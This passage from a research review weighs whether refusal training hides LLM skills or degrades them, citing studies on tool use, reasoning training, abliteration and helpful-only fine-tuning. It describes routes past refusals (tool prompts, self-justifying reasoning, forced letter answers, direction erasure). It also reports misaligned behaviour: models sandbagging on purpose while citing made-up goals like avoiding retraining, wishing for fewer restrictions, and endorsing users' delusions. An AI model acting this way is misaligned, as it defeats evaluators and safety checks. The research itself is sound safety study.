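The repaired models test skill more directly, because the gating account predicts that restoring refusal won't change skill. Chhabra and colleagues measured each model before and after the repair on five general tests and on tests of its specialty. Most scores moved by less than three points, some up and some down. The exception was the Gemma finance model, which lost 5 points on a test of yes-or-no reading questions and 3.5 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Its refusals also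 improved the most. The coupling account would predict a loss of skill alongside the largest gain in refusal, but this happened in only one model of five, and that model's scores on two of the other general tests hardly changed.

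## Whether the effects spread to other tasks and traits

Most refusal training takes place in conversation. Developers then give the model tools, train it further on mathematics and code, and sometimes train the refusals out again to test its skills. Each step can have side effects, and the gating and coupling accounts differ on which to expect.

### Refused in chat, carried out with tools

*Behavior Beyond Text* found that refusals learned in conversation carry over poorly to tool calls. It compared matched versions of the same requests in five open models. One version was an ordinary chat message, and another also gave the model tools for the job, such as one that places a trade or one that retrieves a patient's record. Fixed rules flagged forbidden calls, such as those that requested protected health data or skipped a required approval. The rules flagged at most 3.4 per cent of harmless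 runs, so false alarms can explain little of the results that follow.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Harmful requests that led to a forbidden call | Forbidden calls among requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75.3% | 54.4% | 51.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 17.2% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 11.2% | 9.8% |

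Refusals in chat poorly predicted behaviour with tools. Qwen3 and Llama refused about the same share of harmful chat requests, but Qwen3 then made a forbidden tool call for more than half of the requests it had refused, and Llama for less than a quarter. Command R looks safest mainly because it called a tool for only 11 per cent of harmful requests, though every one of those calls broke a rule.

Stronger models have the same problem. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and found that all six sometimes made a forbidden tool call and refused the request in the same conversation. This happened 219 times even when the models were instructed to check that each action was authorised. Some of these cases are less contradictory than they sound, because the study scored the last message, which the model wrote after its tool calls.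 A model that opened patient records and then declined to pass them on therefore counts as having both acted and refused.

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, changed the prompt in steps to find out which part of the tool setting affects refusal. They first gave eight open models the harmful tasks from AgentHarm as plain chat. Next they added a standing instruction to behave as an agent, which had no consistent effect. Then they made the tools visible but asked for an answer in plain English, and finally they told the model to act. The table shows refusal rates for five of the eight models.

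| Model | Chat | Tools visible, answer in English | Told to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

Merely seeing the tools lowered refusal in all eight models. The comparison is imperfect because a second language model judged the chat answers, while the tool runs were scored on whether the model called the functions the harmful task needed. But this difference is unlikely to account for a fall from 94 to 10 per cent.

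The models still registered harm in the tool prompts. Rodríguez and colleagues took the direction that separated harmful from harmless requests in chat and applied it to these prompts. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt, it picked out the harmful one 76 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the model. But the models needed a stronger harm reading to refuse. In chat they refused even requests with a weak reading, whereas with tools they mostly refused only those with a strong one.

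### Why a gate learned in chat would leak

The gating account easily explains this pattern. Refusal training rewards a model for declining in text, in prompts laid out as conversations, and need not reward it for withholding a function call. A gate learned this way may depend on features of a conversation that are missing when the prompt contains tool descriptions and the reply can be a structured command. The model learned to recognise harm and to make function calls in other training, so it would keep both abilities when the gate stopped working.

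Some direct evidence supports a weakened gate. In four of the five models in *Behavior Beyond Text*, activation along the refusal direction fell when tools were present, and in all five, weaker activation was associated with forbidden calls. But resetting the activation to its level in chat removed only 24 per cent of Qwen3's forbidden calls and 13 per cent of Llama's. It removed 90 per cent of Gemma's, almost always because the model stopped calling tools altogether. The direction is also a doubtful measure of refusal in Qwen3 and Gemma, since erasing it made them refuse more in chat. Weaker activation along this direction therefore explains only part of the leak.

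A supporter of coupling can accept that the gate leaks and still argue that refusal training damaged something. Rodríguez and colleagues found that seven of their eight models used partly different neurons to register harm in chat and in tool use (the method didn't suit the architecture of the eighth, gpt-oss). In each setting, the harm reading fell further when they switched off the neurons that mattered most there than when they switched off those that mattered most in the other setting. If refusal training mostly changed computations the model uses in conversation, it might have weakened the model's ability to write a harmful explanation without affecting its ability to call a harmful function. The tool tests also demand little skill. A model that has lost much of its ability to plan an attack can still make a single call with the right arguments.

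This version defends the coupling account but gives up most of the protection that a loss of skill was supposed to offer, because anybody could get round the loss by giving the model tools. It also suggests an experiment. A model that attempts with tools what it refuses in chat has unmodified weights, so no removal method has damaged it and *d* is 1. Comparing its work with a baseline model's would measure *k*, the effect of refusal training on competence. Both models would have to do the same tasks, because the gate fails more often on requests that look mildly harmful, and those may also be the easier ones. The tool studies recorded whether the models acted, but not how good their work was.

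Rodríguez and colleagues also can't tell when the difference between the settings arose. It could come from pretraining, refusal training that used only conversations, or later training in tool use. If later training is the cause, teaching a model a harmless skill weakened its refusals, as training in reasoning has done.

### Reasoning training that weakens refusal

The chat model that Huang and colleagues studied gave far more harmful answers after it learned to reason. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) investigated why this happens. They gave the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT test to open reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, and to the chat models these were trained from. Some of the reasoning models had learned by imitating worked solutions, some by reinforcement learning and some by both. The reasoning training covered subjects such as mathematics, science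 and code, and none of it concerned harmful requests.

The chat models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5 per cent of the requests, while the reasoning models did so for between 60 and 95 per cent. The threshold for harm was low, at 2 on a scale from 1 (completely safe) to 5, so some of these answers may have been only mildly harmful, but the gap is far too large for the threshold to explain.

In many cases the model justified helping by assuming the request was harmless. Asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, although the request did not mention this. Other models decided that the question must be hypothetical or meant for a story. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking and found it in 20 to 60 per cent of the harmful answers, depending on the model, so it does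 not explain all of them.

The models could still recognise harm. In more than 85 per cent of the self-jailbreaking cases, they correctly identified the request as harmful or illegal in their chain of thought before finding an excuse. When asked directly whether the requests were safe, the reasoning models classified 95 to 99 per cent correctly. They hadn't copied the excuses from their training text. Yong and Bach searched the 1,000 examples used to train the s1.1 models for common phrases such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical", and found none.

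To test whether the excuses mattered, the researchers took 102 chains of thought from s1.1-7B and stopped each one at an excuse. They regenerated that sentence until it contained no excuse, then compared how the two versions affected the model's activations. The excuse raised a measure of compliance by 3.1 and lowered a measure of perceived harm by 2.9, while the replacement changed both by 0.2 or less. Raising the perceived-harm measure again after an excuse made the model refuse more often.

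Another possible explanation is that any further training wears away behaviour that a model learned late. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, tested this by training eight models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The share of harmful answers rose by an average of 5.27 points. When they trained the models on the same problem texts with the reasoning removed, so that the model only had to copy earlier information, the average change was −0.05 points. So exposure to the text of mathematics problems wasn't enough to weaken refusal.

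Individual models varied widely around the average. Harmful answers rose by 14 points in Mixtral 8x7B and fell slightly in two other models. The style of the solutions also mattered. When Yan and colleagues rewrote them to take shortcuts, such as confirming a first guess without checking it, every model gave harmful answers more often than before. When they edited the shortcuts out, five of the eight models did so less often.

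Some of the effect appears without any training. Qwen3 models can answer with or without a chain of thought. Turning it on in the 32-billion-parameter version raised the rate of harmful answers from 7.6 to 23.1 per cent and accuracy on mathematics from 11.7 to 42.9 per cent. Longer reasoning helps the model get more mathematics right, but also gives it more chances to find a justification for answering a harmful request.

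### When influence runs from skill to safety

The coupling account holds that refusal training alters competence. In reasoning training, a change in skill alters willingness instead, so it isn't direct evidence for coupling. A defender of gating can say that reasoning training accidentally removed refusals, and that competence rose because the developers were training it. Neither change implies that learning to refuse had made the model worse at mathematics.

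But the results make it harder to regard refusal as a separate gate in front of the model's skills. A reasoning model often decides whether to refuse or comply at the end of a chain of thought, which it builds with the same general ability it uses on a mathematics problem. If refusal depends partly on reasoning, changing how the model reasons will also change its refusals. The slight overlap between the safety and reasoning directions in Qwen 2.5 models would fit this explanation.

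Safety training could in turn affect a model's skills. The easiest way to stop a model from reasoning its way past a refusal is to stop it from reasoning. Huang and colleagues' DirectRefusal examples did this, and the model's mathematical performance fell sharply. On this view, the safety tax comes from the method used to make refusals reliable, and other methods might avoid it.

A model can learn to reason and to refuse together without getting obviously worse at either. Yong and Bach added 50 examples of careful reasoning about harmful requests to the 1,000 examples used to train s1.1-7B, then repeated the training from the same chat model. The new model refused more than 95 per cent of harmful requests and did as well as s1.1-7B on graduate-level science and competition mathematics. When it answered safely, its chain of thought still contained excuses for complying about 37 per cent of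 the time. Huang and colleagues trained a larger model of the same series on safety examples after its reasoning training, and its reasoning got worse. The two experiments also used different styles of examples, so the order of training may not be the whole explanation for the different results.

### From narrow training to a new character

Training can also change traits that have little to do with reasoning or refusal, and the best-known case is emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* summarises work that compared a model's internal features before and after training on bad advice about one narrow topic. The training had left the model "stereotypically malicious" on other topics. Several of the features that strengthened most were related to misaligned personas, and experiments showed that these helped to cause the bad behaviour. The narrow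 training seems to have made the model act like a character who gives bad advice about everything.

Training data that seems harmless can have milder effects of the same kind. *Selective generalization* mentions a model that began to prefer conspiracy-theory media after training on risky economic decisions. Measured rates of emergent misalignment deserve some caution, though, because *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that many answers a standard evaluation had classed as misaligned "didn't seem to belong" in that class.

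Training a model to comply with every request could plausibly cause this kind of spread, because the model practises writing harmful text. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI used for internal evaluations, sometimes recommended suicide to users who had said nothing to prompt it, and that further training on harmless text written by people made the problem worse.

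### What happens to helpful-only models

The most thorough study of such models is Khursheed, Sosis and Roger (2026), *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*. They tested Jinx 32B (a helpful-only version of Qwen3 32B), a version of Qwen3.5 with its refusal direction erased, and helpful-only versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. None of the five behaved simply like the original model with the refusals removed.

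Jinx was the most misaligned of the models. On a standard set of open-ended questions, it often suggested dangerous or criminal actions and sometimes expressed a wish for world domination. Helpful-only Sonnet 4 gave misaligned answers much less often, and these usually expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. The erased Qwen also gave some misaligned answers. Khursheed and colleagues note that training against refusal can naturally teach a model to prefer fewer limits, and that this preference could be very dangerous in a highly capable system.

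Helpful-only training also did not remove refusal completely. Helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often refused harmful prompts, and helpful-only Opus 4.5 sometimes did. Jinx and helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often complied with a harmful request, then expressed regret and called their answer inappropriate when the user asked about it. This supports a modest form of the gating account. The training changed the first reply without changing the rest of the character that declines such requests, so the model's willingness to comply was more superficial than the values it professed.

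Other traits had shifted a good deal. Jinx, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and the erased Qwen often supported users who described delusions, as if in learning not to refuse they had also learned not to object. Most of the models kept helping with harmful requests even when a standing instruction told them to decline. They could follow other instructions, so they weren't simply obeying whoever instructed them.

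When a refusal gate is removed, a model's answers can reflect other training rather than the baseline model's neutral knowledge. The developer of the Qwen models trains them to avoid or slant answers about subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. In figures that one of the researchers gave in a discussion of the work, unmodified Qwen3.5 gave the party's view on such questions 72.5 per cent of the time, and either gave that view or refused 93.5 per cent of the time. With refusal erased, both figures were 96.5 per cent, so slanted answers had replaced the refusals.

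### Separating the causes

Khursheed and colleagues didn't know how developers had trained most existing helpful-only models, so they made their own from Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. They trained these on examples of compliance with harmful prompts, mixed with mathematics problems to protect general skills. The new models shared many of the existing models' faults, including frequent expressions of regret and some misalignment that generally grew during training. The Haiku version seemed subtly misaligned and often expressed a wish for greater capabilities.

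Since any extra training might disturb a model, a control replaced the examples of harmful compliance with the same amount of harmless data. The control models rarely complied with harmful requests and showed no egregious misalignment. So the content of the examples caused the effects, rather than the extra training itself.

This control doesn't show which aspect of the content matters. A model trained on examples of harmful compliance learns to stop refusing but also practises producing harmful text, as the models in the studies of emergent misalignment did. The erased Qwen helps separate the two effects because erasing a direction involves no harmful examples. It still showed some misalignment and agreed with delusions, which suggests that part of the change comes from losing refusal itself. But unlike Haiku, it had no matched control, and a crude edit could have disturbed it in other ways.

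A commenter who had run similar experiments reported that plain instructions in the examples led to much less misalignment than explicitly obedient or enthusiastic ones. This result is informal, but it would make sense if the model were learning what sort of character answers such requests.

### What character training repaired

If the faults come from the character the model picks up, training a better character should reduce them. Khursheed and colleagues wrote a constitution, a document describing how a coherent helpful-only model should behave, and used it to train new models in two ways. The first added questions and answers about the constitution to the compliance training, and the second also trained the models on synthetic documents based on the constitution.

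Both methods improved on plain compliance training. The models gave fewer misaligned answers, expressed less regret after complying, and were more likely to refuse when a standing instruction required it. The Qwen versions also gave fewer slanted answers about China. Without an instruction to refuse, all the models still complied with harmful requests at a high rate. These results are evidence against the idea that making a model willing to do harmful tasks inevitably changes the rest of its character. Developers can weaken the connection through how they train the model.

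But the repair was incomplete, and the models still often supported users' delusions despite training meant to prevent it. They were also colder than the originals. When a user mentioned a bereavement and then asked an unrelated question, ordinary Claude models nearly always expressed sympathy, while many helpful-only ones just answered. A standing instruction to be compassionate brought back some of the warmth, so the models could still express sympathy and were only less likely to do so unprompted.

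In a test of deliberate underperformance, the document-trained models also did badly on purpose much more often than ordinary models or the other helpful-only models. Sometimes they did so when they had been given no goal, and they mentioned goals they had made up in their chains of thought, such as being deployed or avoiding retraining.

### Readier to state a falsehood

Arditi and colleagues found that erasing the refusal direction lowers scores on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. The loss can be large even when general knowledge scores barely change. In *What does abliteration actually cost*, a version of Qwen3.5 27B with the direction erased lost 0.66 points on a general knowledge test but 5.75 and 6.87 points on two versions of TruthfulQA.

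Another LessWrong post, *What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you*, investigates whether an erased model has lost the true answers or has only become less likely to give them. The site's automated screening rejected the post under its rule against text that language models helped to write, so its figures deserve less weight than the other evidence here until someone replicates them.

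One test offers a choice between one true answer and one popular but false answer, because test-takers can often eliminate options in the usual multiple-choice format without knowing the answer. After careful erasure, the 27-billion-weight Qwen model favoured the true answer 46.3 per cent of the time, down from 49.9. A simple classifier reading the model's activations could still tell true statements from false ones with 86.7 per cent accuracy, against 87.3 before. The information remained almost as easy to read from the activations, but the model used it less often in its answers.

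The difference was greater when the models wrote their own answers. Qwen asserted at least one falsehood on 18.6 per cent of the questions before erasure and 30.6 per cent after. Llama 3.1 8B went from 42.2 to 47.7 per cent. Gemma 2 9B didn't change, as the post had predicted because Gemma showed no loss on the two-option version. The judges were two language models from the same family that agreed only moderately with human graders, and each model underwent a single erasure. Even so, the gap for Qwen is large enough to be worth trying to reproduce.

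The usual check for a clean erasure measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move on ordinary prompts, and for Qwen they hardly moved. This check would miss all of these effects because they appear only on questions with a tempting wrong answer.

The post concludes that the model kept its knowledge and changed its disposition. The evidence fits this conclusion but doesn't establish it for every false answer. Much of the increase came from invented details in otherwise correct answers. For example, the original Qwen model said that the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" has no recorded composer, while the erased model confidently named one. A classifier that can separate true statements from false ones doesn't show that the model stored that particular fact correctly. Holding back a guess when the answer is uncertain may also be a skill that erasure damaged.

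Erasing refusal can also change a model's dispositions on tasks that don't test truthfulness. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) tested models from several families across 21,600 decisions under uncertainty and found that erasing refusal changed how they decide. This makes it harder to explain the side effects as a peculiarity of TruthfulQA.

### Competence or character

The gating account can explain most of these findings. Supporting a delusion, expressing regret and wishing for fewer restrictions concern how a model uses its abilities. The bereaved user got less sympathy until the model was instructed to offer it, and the erased Qwen still encoded which statements were true. On this reading, refusal training and its removal change a model's goals and manner but not its skills.

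The gating account treats refusal as a change in willingness to attempt harmful tasks, but these side effects go well beyond that. A model that has become more agreeable in general differs from its baseline even on requests it would never have refused. If refusal training and refusal removal both alter a model's general character, removing refusal doesn't restore the baseline model, even when the two models have identical skills.

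Whether the change counts as a loss of competence depends on the task. Suppose Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries, stops contradicting his customers. He would still sort the vases correctly in private, but his verdicts are now worthless to a dealer who pays for them, because he just agrees with the dealer. Testing his private judgment would not reveal this decline, but testing the verdicts he gives customers would. For most tasks the two tests give similar results, since nobody has to resist a customer to solve an equation. The results differ in advice, diagnosis and fact-checking, where disagreeing with the user is part of doing the job well.

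Neither result shows what refusal training did to the original model, because the experiments by Khursheed and colleagues and in the TruthfulQA post both start from a safety-trained model and change it. A shift in character could mean that removing refusals also removed a trait that refusal training had added, or that the removal damaged the model. Khursheed and colleagues also gave compliance training to some pretrained models without safety training, and these often became more misaligned than the safety-trained ones. This suggests that safety training gives some protection against developing a bad character, and that this protection partly survives the removal of refusals.

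### When a model does badly on purpose

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, makes competence and goals especially hard to separate. Khursheed and colleagues gave models simple arithmetic problems, a goal, and information suggesting that a high score would interfere with that goal. Helpful-only Opus 4.5 underperformed much more often than ordinary Opus 4.5, but the other existing helpful-only models did so about as often as their ordinary counterparts, or less often.

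In its chains of thought, ordinary Opus 4.5 often identified the situation as a test and rejected the set-up, while the helpful-only version explicitly put the assigned goal ahead of accuracy. Some of the difference may therefore reflect how often each version recognised the test, and the ordinary model might underperform more if it thought the situation was real.

Suppose a model can solve 95 per cent of a set of problems but deliberately fails on 30 per cent of its runs. It scores 0.95 × 0.7, or 66.5 per cent. It never refuses, so an evaluator who looks for refusals records a willingness of 1 and a competence of 66.5 per cent. If the baseline model solves 95 per cent, the recovered fraction is 0.7. The evaluator would usually conclude that refusal training or the removal method had destroyed 30 per cent of the skill, even though the model has lost none of it.

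Harding and Sharadin's definition is right in principle, because a wrong answer given to get a low score isn't an attempt to solve the problem. By that definition, the model's willingness is 0.7 and its competence is still 0.95. But their practical test may not detect these deliberate errors. They count an output as an attempt if it changes when the problem changes, so a model that works out each answer and then reports a slightly higher number would pass. The evaluator would have to find the intention in the chain of thought, where the model might not state it.

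This fault is a problem in a helpful-only model because developers use these models to measure skills that ordinary models refuse to show. Removing refusals is supposed to raise willingness to 1, so that the score equals competence. If it also makes a model more ready to pursue an assigned goal at the expense of accuracy, a low score could again reflect a lack of willingness, but with no refusal to reveal it. The failure is easy to spot in arithmetic, which Opus 4.5 clearly ought to get right, but nobody knows in advance what score the model should reach on a hard virology problem.

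## Which observations could tell the accounts apart

A safety-trained model that writes a bad exploit may lack the skill to write a better one, or it may have the skill and not use it. Observing the same model for longer won't necessarily show which is true, and there is a proof of this for a more general version of the problem.

### Goals, planning and behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer can work out what someone wants from what they do, if the person doesn't always act sensibly. They split an agent into a reward function *R*, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into choices. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and all of its biases. The agent's behaviour is then

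*π = p(R)*

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function, because one can always choose a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any goal.

Suppose a model answers a request for a cake recipe and declines a request for bomb-making instructions. At least three explanations are consistent with this behavior.

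- A skilled planner picks the action with the highest value. Answering the cake request and declining the bomb request are each worth 1, and the alternatives are worth 0.
- A perverse planner picks the action with the lowest value, and all the values have the opposite sign.
- An indifferent planner gives these two replies regardless, and the model values nothing.

More requests wouldn't help, since each explanation can be adjusted to fit them. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. Odd explanations like these are about as short as any can be, because a program that describes the behaviour needs only a few extra instructions to produce them. They also argue, without a full proof, that the explanation people would find reasonable is longer, because it has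 to specify where the agent falls short of its goals. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what agents want or how rational they are, which observation can't supply.

The dispute about refusal training is narrower, because whether an exploit works can be checked against an outside standard. But competence means succeeding when the model tries, and saying whether it tried is a claim about its goals.

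Interventions that change the reward avoid part of the problem. If we add 5 to the value of answering the bomb request, the skilled planner starts to answer it while the other two still decline. If we instead add 5 to the value of declining, only the perverse planner starts to answer.

This works if the intervention changed the reward and left the planner alone. Nobody can add a reward to a language model that cleanly. Researchers erase a direction or train the model further, and either may also damage its planning. They therefore still need an assumption that behaviour alone couldn't justify, now about how much damage the removal does, but experiments can measure that damage.

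Internal measurements also help, because the theorem assumes the observer sees only behaviour. If a model's activations contain the answer that it declines to give, it isn't just producing a stock reply. These measurements can mislead too. If pushing a retrained model along its old refusal direction has no effect, the retraining may have removed that control or only rotated it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes the remedy, which is to re-estimate the direction in each retrained model and repeat the test. Across four model families, all but one of the training methods the paper covers preserved the function of the original direction.

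### A full cycle on one model

The most informative experiment would make three copies of a model that has had instruction training but no refusal training. The first copy stays as it is. The second goes through refusal training and then a method that removes refusal. The third goes through only the removal method.

Suppose the untouched copy solves 80 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. After the removal method, the never-refusing copy solves 72 per cent and the refusal-trained copy solves 60 per cent. The method alone reduces the skill by a tenth. The effect of refusal training is the ratio of the two treated copies' scores, 60 / 72, or 0.83. The worked example reached the same figure by assuming that removal damages hacking and ordinary programming equally. This comparison doesn't need that assumption, because both measurements come from the hacking tasks.

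If the two treated copies scored the same on hard enough tasks, coupling would be false for that recipe and those tasks. If the refusal-trained copy scored lower, the one good reply left to a defender of gating would be that the removal method does more harm to a model that has refusal to remove, since erasing a refusal direction may barely affect a model that doesn't use it. This reply would be weaker if two unrelated removal methods gave the same ratio. A fourth copy, trained for equally long on harmless examples in the same style as the refusals, would show whether learning to refuse matters or whether any extra training does.

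Earlier studies have tested parts of this design. Nikolić and colleagues tested the first two copies, but not one that went through the removal without the refusal training. Souly and colleagues came close to testing that missing copy. They tried 37 kinds of prompt on Dolphin, a model that willingly answers forbidden requests, and found that the prompts that did most to make safety-trained models comply tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. Dolphin had no refusals to get past, so the loss was removal damage.

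A developer could run the whole cycle. Yuan and colleagues had two models that differed only in the kind of safety training they received, and a third with no safety training would have been the missing baseline. Nikolić and colleagues ask developers to give researchers access to such models.

### Counting refusals, and the order of training

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the middle of the cycle on three chat models in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. To study whether refusing a harmful request and admitting ignorance share a mechanism, they trained the models further to do one, the other or both. On a trivia test, they counted right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. The table shows the scores before and after the models were trained to refuse harmful requests. The last column shows the share of answered questions that the model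 got right.

| Model | Right, of all questions | Refused | Right, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 63.1% → 48.5% | 17.2% → 32.3% | 76.1% → 71.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.3% → 39.5% | 24.5% → 40.0% | 59.9% → 65.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 68.2% → 45.5% | 12.2% → 41.9% | 77.7% → 78.3% |

When Gemma answered, it was right as often as before, so its apparent loss of a third of its knowledge seems to come from answering less often rather than from lost competence. Only Llama was less accurate on the questions it attempted. The models may have declined mostly the hard questions, though, which could mask a modest loss of competence. Gemma also fell from 71.2 to 56.7 per cent on MMLU, but Son and colleagues don't list refusals for that test, so the drop could come from refusals or lost competence.

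The order of training mattered. Llama solved 65.5 per cent of the GSM8K mathematics problems at the start, 66.6 per cent after training first to admit ignorance and then to refuse unsafe requests, and 35.3 per cent after training on the same two datasets in the opposite order. A full cycle therefore tests one recipe, and a conclusion about "refusal training" in general would require testing several. The starting models were also finished chat models that already refused harmful requests, so this experiment has no true baseline either.

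### Asking for a single letter

Some of a refusing model's knowledge can be measured without removing anything from the model. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) rewrote the multiple-choice questions in WMDP, a test of weapons-related knowledge, as open questions without answer options. They put each open question to Llama 3.1 8B ten times and to Qwen3 8B eight times. Llama in particular refused many of them. When the same questions came with four options and an instruction to reply with only a letter, the models almost never refused.

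When choosing a lettered answer, the models were about as accurate on questions they mostly refused in open form as on questions they never refused. In several subjects they scored as well or better on the refused questions, so the result isn't explained by the test being too easy to show a difference.

The instruction, rather than the list of options, suppressed refusal. On questions that Llama mostly refused, the probability that its reply would begin with "I", as in "I cannot", fell from about 0.5 to 0.05 when the instruction was present. Its activations were also much closer to those for harmless prompts. When Epifantsev and colleagues switched off the ten attention heads that contributed most to choosing a letter, the probability of the right letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65 and that of a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads had no such effect. This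 causal result holds only for Llama, as refusals did not come back in Qwen.

Both formats use the same weights, so there is no removal damage to correct for. The result rules out the idea that these two models refuse the questions whose answers they have lost. It doesn't rule out a loss that affected every question equally, or one that brought easy questions down to the level of the rest. Detecting either loss would require giving the same letter test to the models as they were before refusal training.

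Choosing a letter on a multiple-choice test is also a small part of most dangerous tasks. Epifantsev and colleagues cite work in which models exploited the options to answer without seeing the question. The letter test gives good evidence about recall but almost none about planning or carrying out a long task. Comparing models on requests that they refuse in chat but attempt with tools would give better evidence about those skills.

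### Running a model for fewer steps

A change not intended to affect refusal can show whether refusal and skill depend on the same things. Most language models apply each layer once, but a looped model applies one block of weights several times, feeding the output back in. Whoever runs the model can choose the number of loops and may use fewer to save computation.

In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) cut the loops in three Ouro models from four to one. They measured how well a simple classifier could detect harmful requests from the activations, how many GSM8K problems the model solved, and the refusal gap (the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones). The table shows how much of each remained at one loop.

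| Model | Harm detection kept | Mathematics kept | Refusal gap kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 95% | 55% | 36% |
| Ouro 1.4B Thinking | 96% | 40% | 16% |
| Ouro 2.6B Thinking | 99% | 65% | 56% |

Harm detection clearly outlasted refusal in all three models. The difference between mathematics and refusal is less certain, because its confidence interval excluded zero only for the 1.4B Thinking model.

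Ordinary models showed the opposite pattern. With two of its 28 layers removed, Qwen3 1.7B kept 62.5 per cent of its mathematics performance and 89 per cent of its refusal gap. So refusal and a skill can each fail while much of the other survives, which counts against any view on which one simply depends on the other. But these results come from different models under different cuts, and comparing them can't show what refusal training did to the skill.

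In another experiment from the same work, Azizi and colleagues gave Ouro 1.4B further refusal training. At four loops, the share of 120 mathematics problems it solved rose from 78.3 to 80.0 per cent, but at one loop it fell from 43.3 to 31.7 per cent. A version trained at randomly chosen numbers of loops did no better at one loop, solving 30.0 per cent. Refusal training may thus have caused a loss of skill that shows only when the model has little computation to spare. The evidence is thin, because the drop at one loop amounts to only 14 problems. The trained versions also refused more than half of all harmless requests at one loop, so some of the missing solutions may be refusals.

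### Faults that imitate one account or the other

Automated safety judges can mistake a broken answer for a harmful one. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained small chat models on harmless tasks, including a science quiz in which the correct answer is a single letter. Some of the models then answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, a model trained to judge safety, marked many of these replies as unsafe. For the version of Qwen3 8B that did best on the quiz, the share of answers judged harmful rose from 6.8 to 35.8 per cent.

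If a method for removing refusal also damages the model's writing, the results can appear to support either account, depending on how they are graded. Suppose the damaged model responds to 100 harmful requests with 40 real answers and 60 pieces of gibberish. A judge that counts all 100 as harmful compliance makes it look as though refusal is gone and the skill is intact, which favours gating. A grader that looks for correct answers records 60 failures and no refusals, which favours coupling.

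Azizi and colleagues discarded answers that repeated too many words or phrases before they scored safety. Without this filter, the 1.4B Thinking model's refusal gap was 0.86 lower at one loop than at four. With it, the difference was 0.69, so broken text had exaggerated the effect. A filter like this would miss a one-letter reply, which repeats nothing. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend also measuring perplexity, which is higher when another language model assigns the text a lower probability. Neither check catches a fluent wrong answer. If an evaluator drops broken answers when measuring competence, the score leaves out the damage, so the evaluator has to report the share dropped next to it.

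The choice of harmful requests also affects the result. After training on school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than the original on one set and less safe on another. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) grades answers more carefully, separating willing answers that are helpful from those that aren't, and partial refusals from full ones. It measures skill on entirely different tests.

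A test can also be too easy to show a loss, since a model that solves 98 per cent of it can lose a good deal of ability and still solve 96. When Nikolić and colleagues checked whether a model taught to refuse biology had kept its mathematical ability, they used the easiest of five levels of competition problems. Their 70-billion-weight model had a baseline accuracy of 90.1 per cent at the easiest level and 44.5 at the hardest, so the hardest level would have left more room for a loss to appear. They did test the hard problems with prompts that get past refusals, and the damage didn't grow with difficulty, but that result concerns the effect of bypassing refusals, not of refusal training.

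A third fault is to use harmful tasks that need mostly harmless skills, like the sums about smuggled cargo. Such tasks favour gating almost automatically. One check is to run the tasks on models that never learned the specialised dangerous skills, such as those O'Brien and colleagues trained on text with material about biological threats filtered out. If these models do as well as models trained on unfiltered text, the tasks can't detect a loss of dangerous skill, whatever their subject.

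### Possible results and what they favour

The table assumes that the evaluator counts refusals, tool failures and broken answers separately from failed attempts.

| Result | Account it favours | Reason or remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| After the same removal method, the refusal-trained copy matches the never-refusing copy on hard, specialised tasks | Gating | Refusal training cost nothing measurable under that recipe |
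| The refusal-trained copy scores lower, with two unrelated removal methods, and the untrained part of the skill doesn't return in a relearning test | Coupling | A hidden skill should have come back |
| The refusal-trained copy scores lower, but brief retraining on unrelated text closes the gap | Gating | The skill was still in the weights |
| Both copies lose the same amount | Gating | The loss is removal damage |
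| A removed model scores below the safety-trained model on permitted tasks, with no baseline | Neither | Shows removal damage only |
| Letter-test accuracy matches the model before refusal training | Gating, for recall | No evidence about planning or long tasks |
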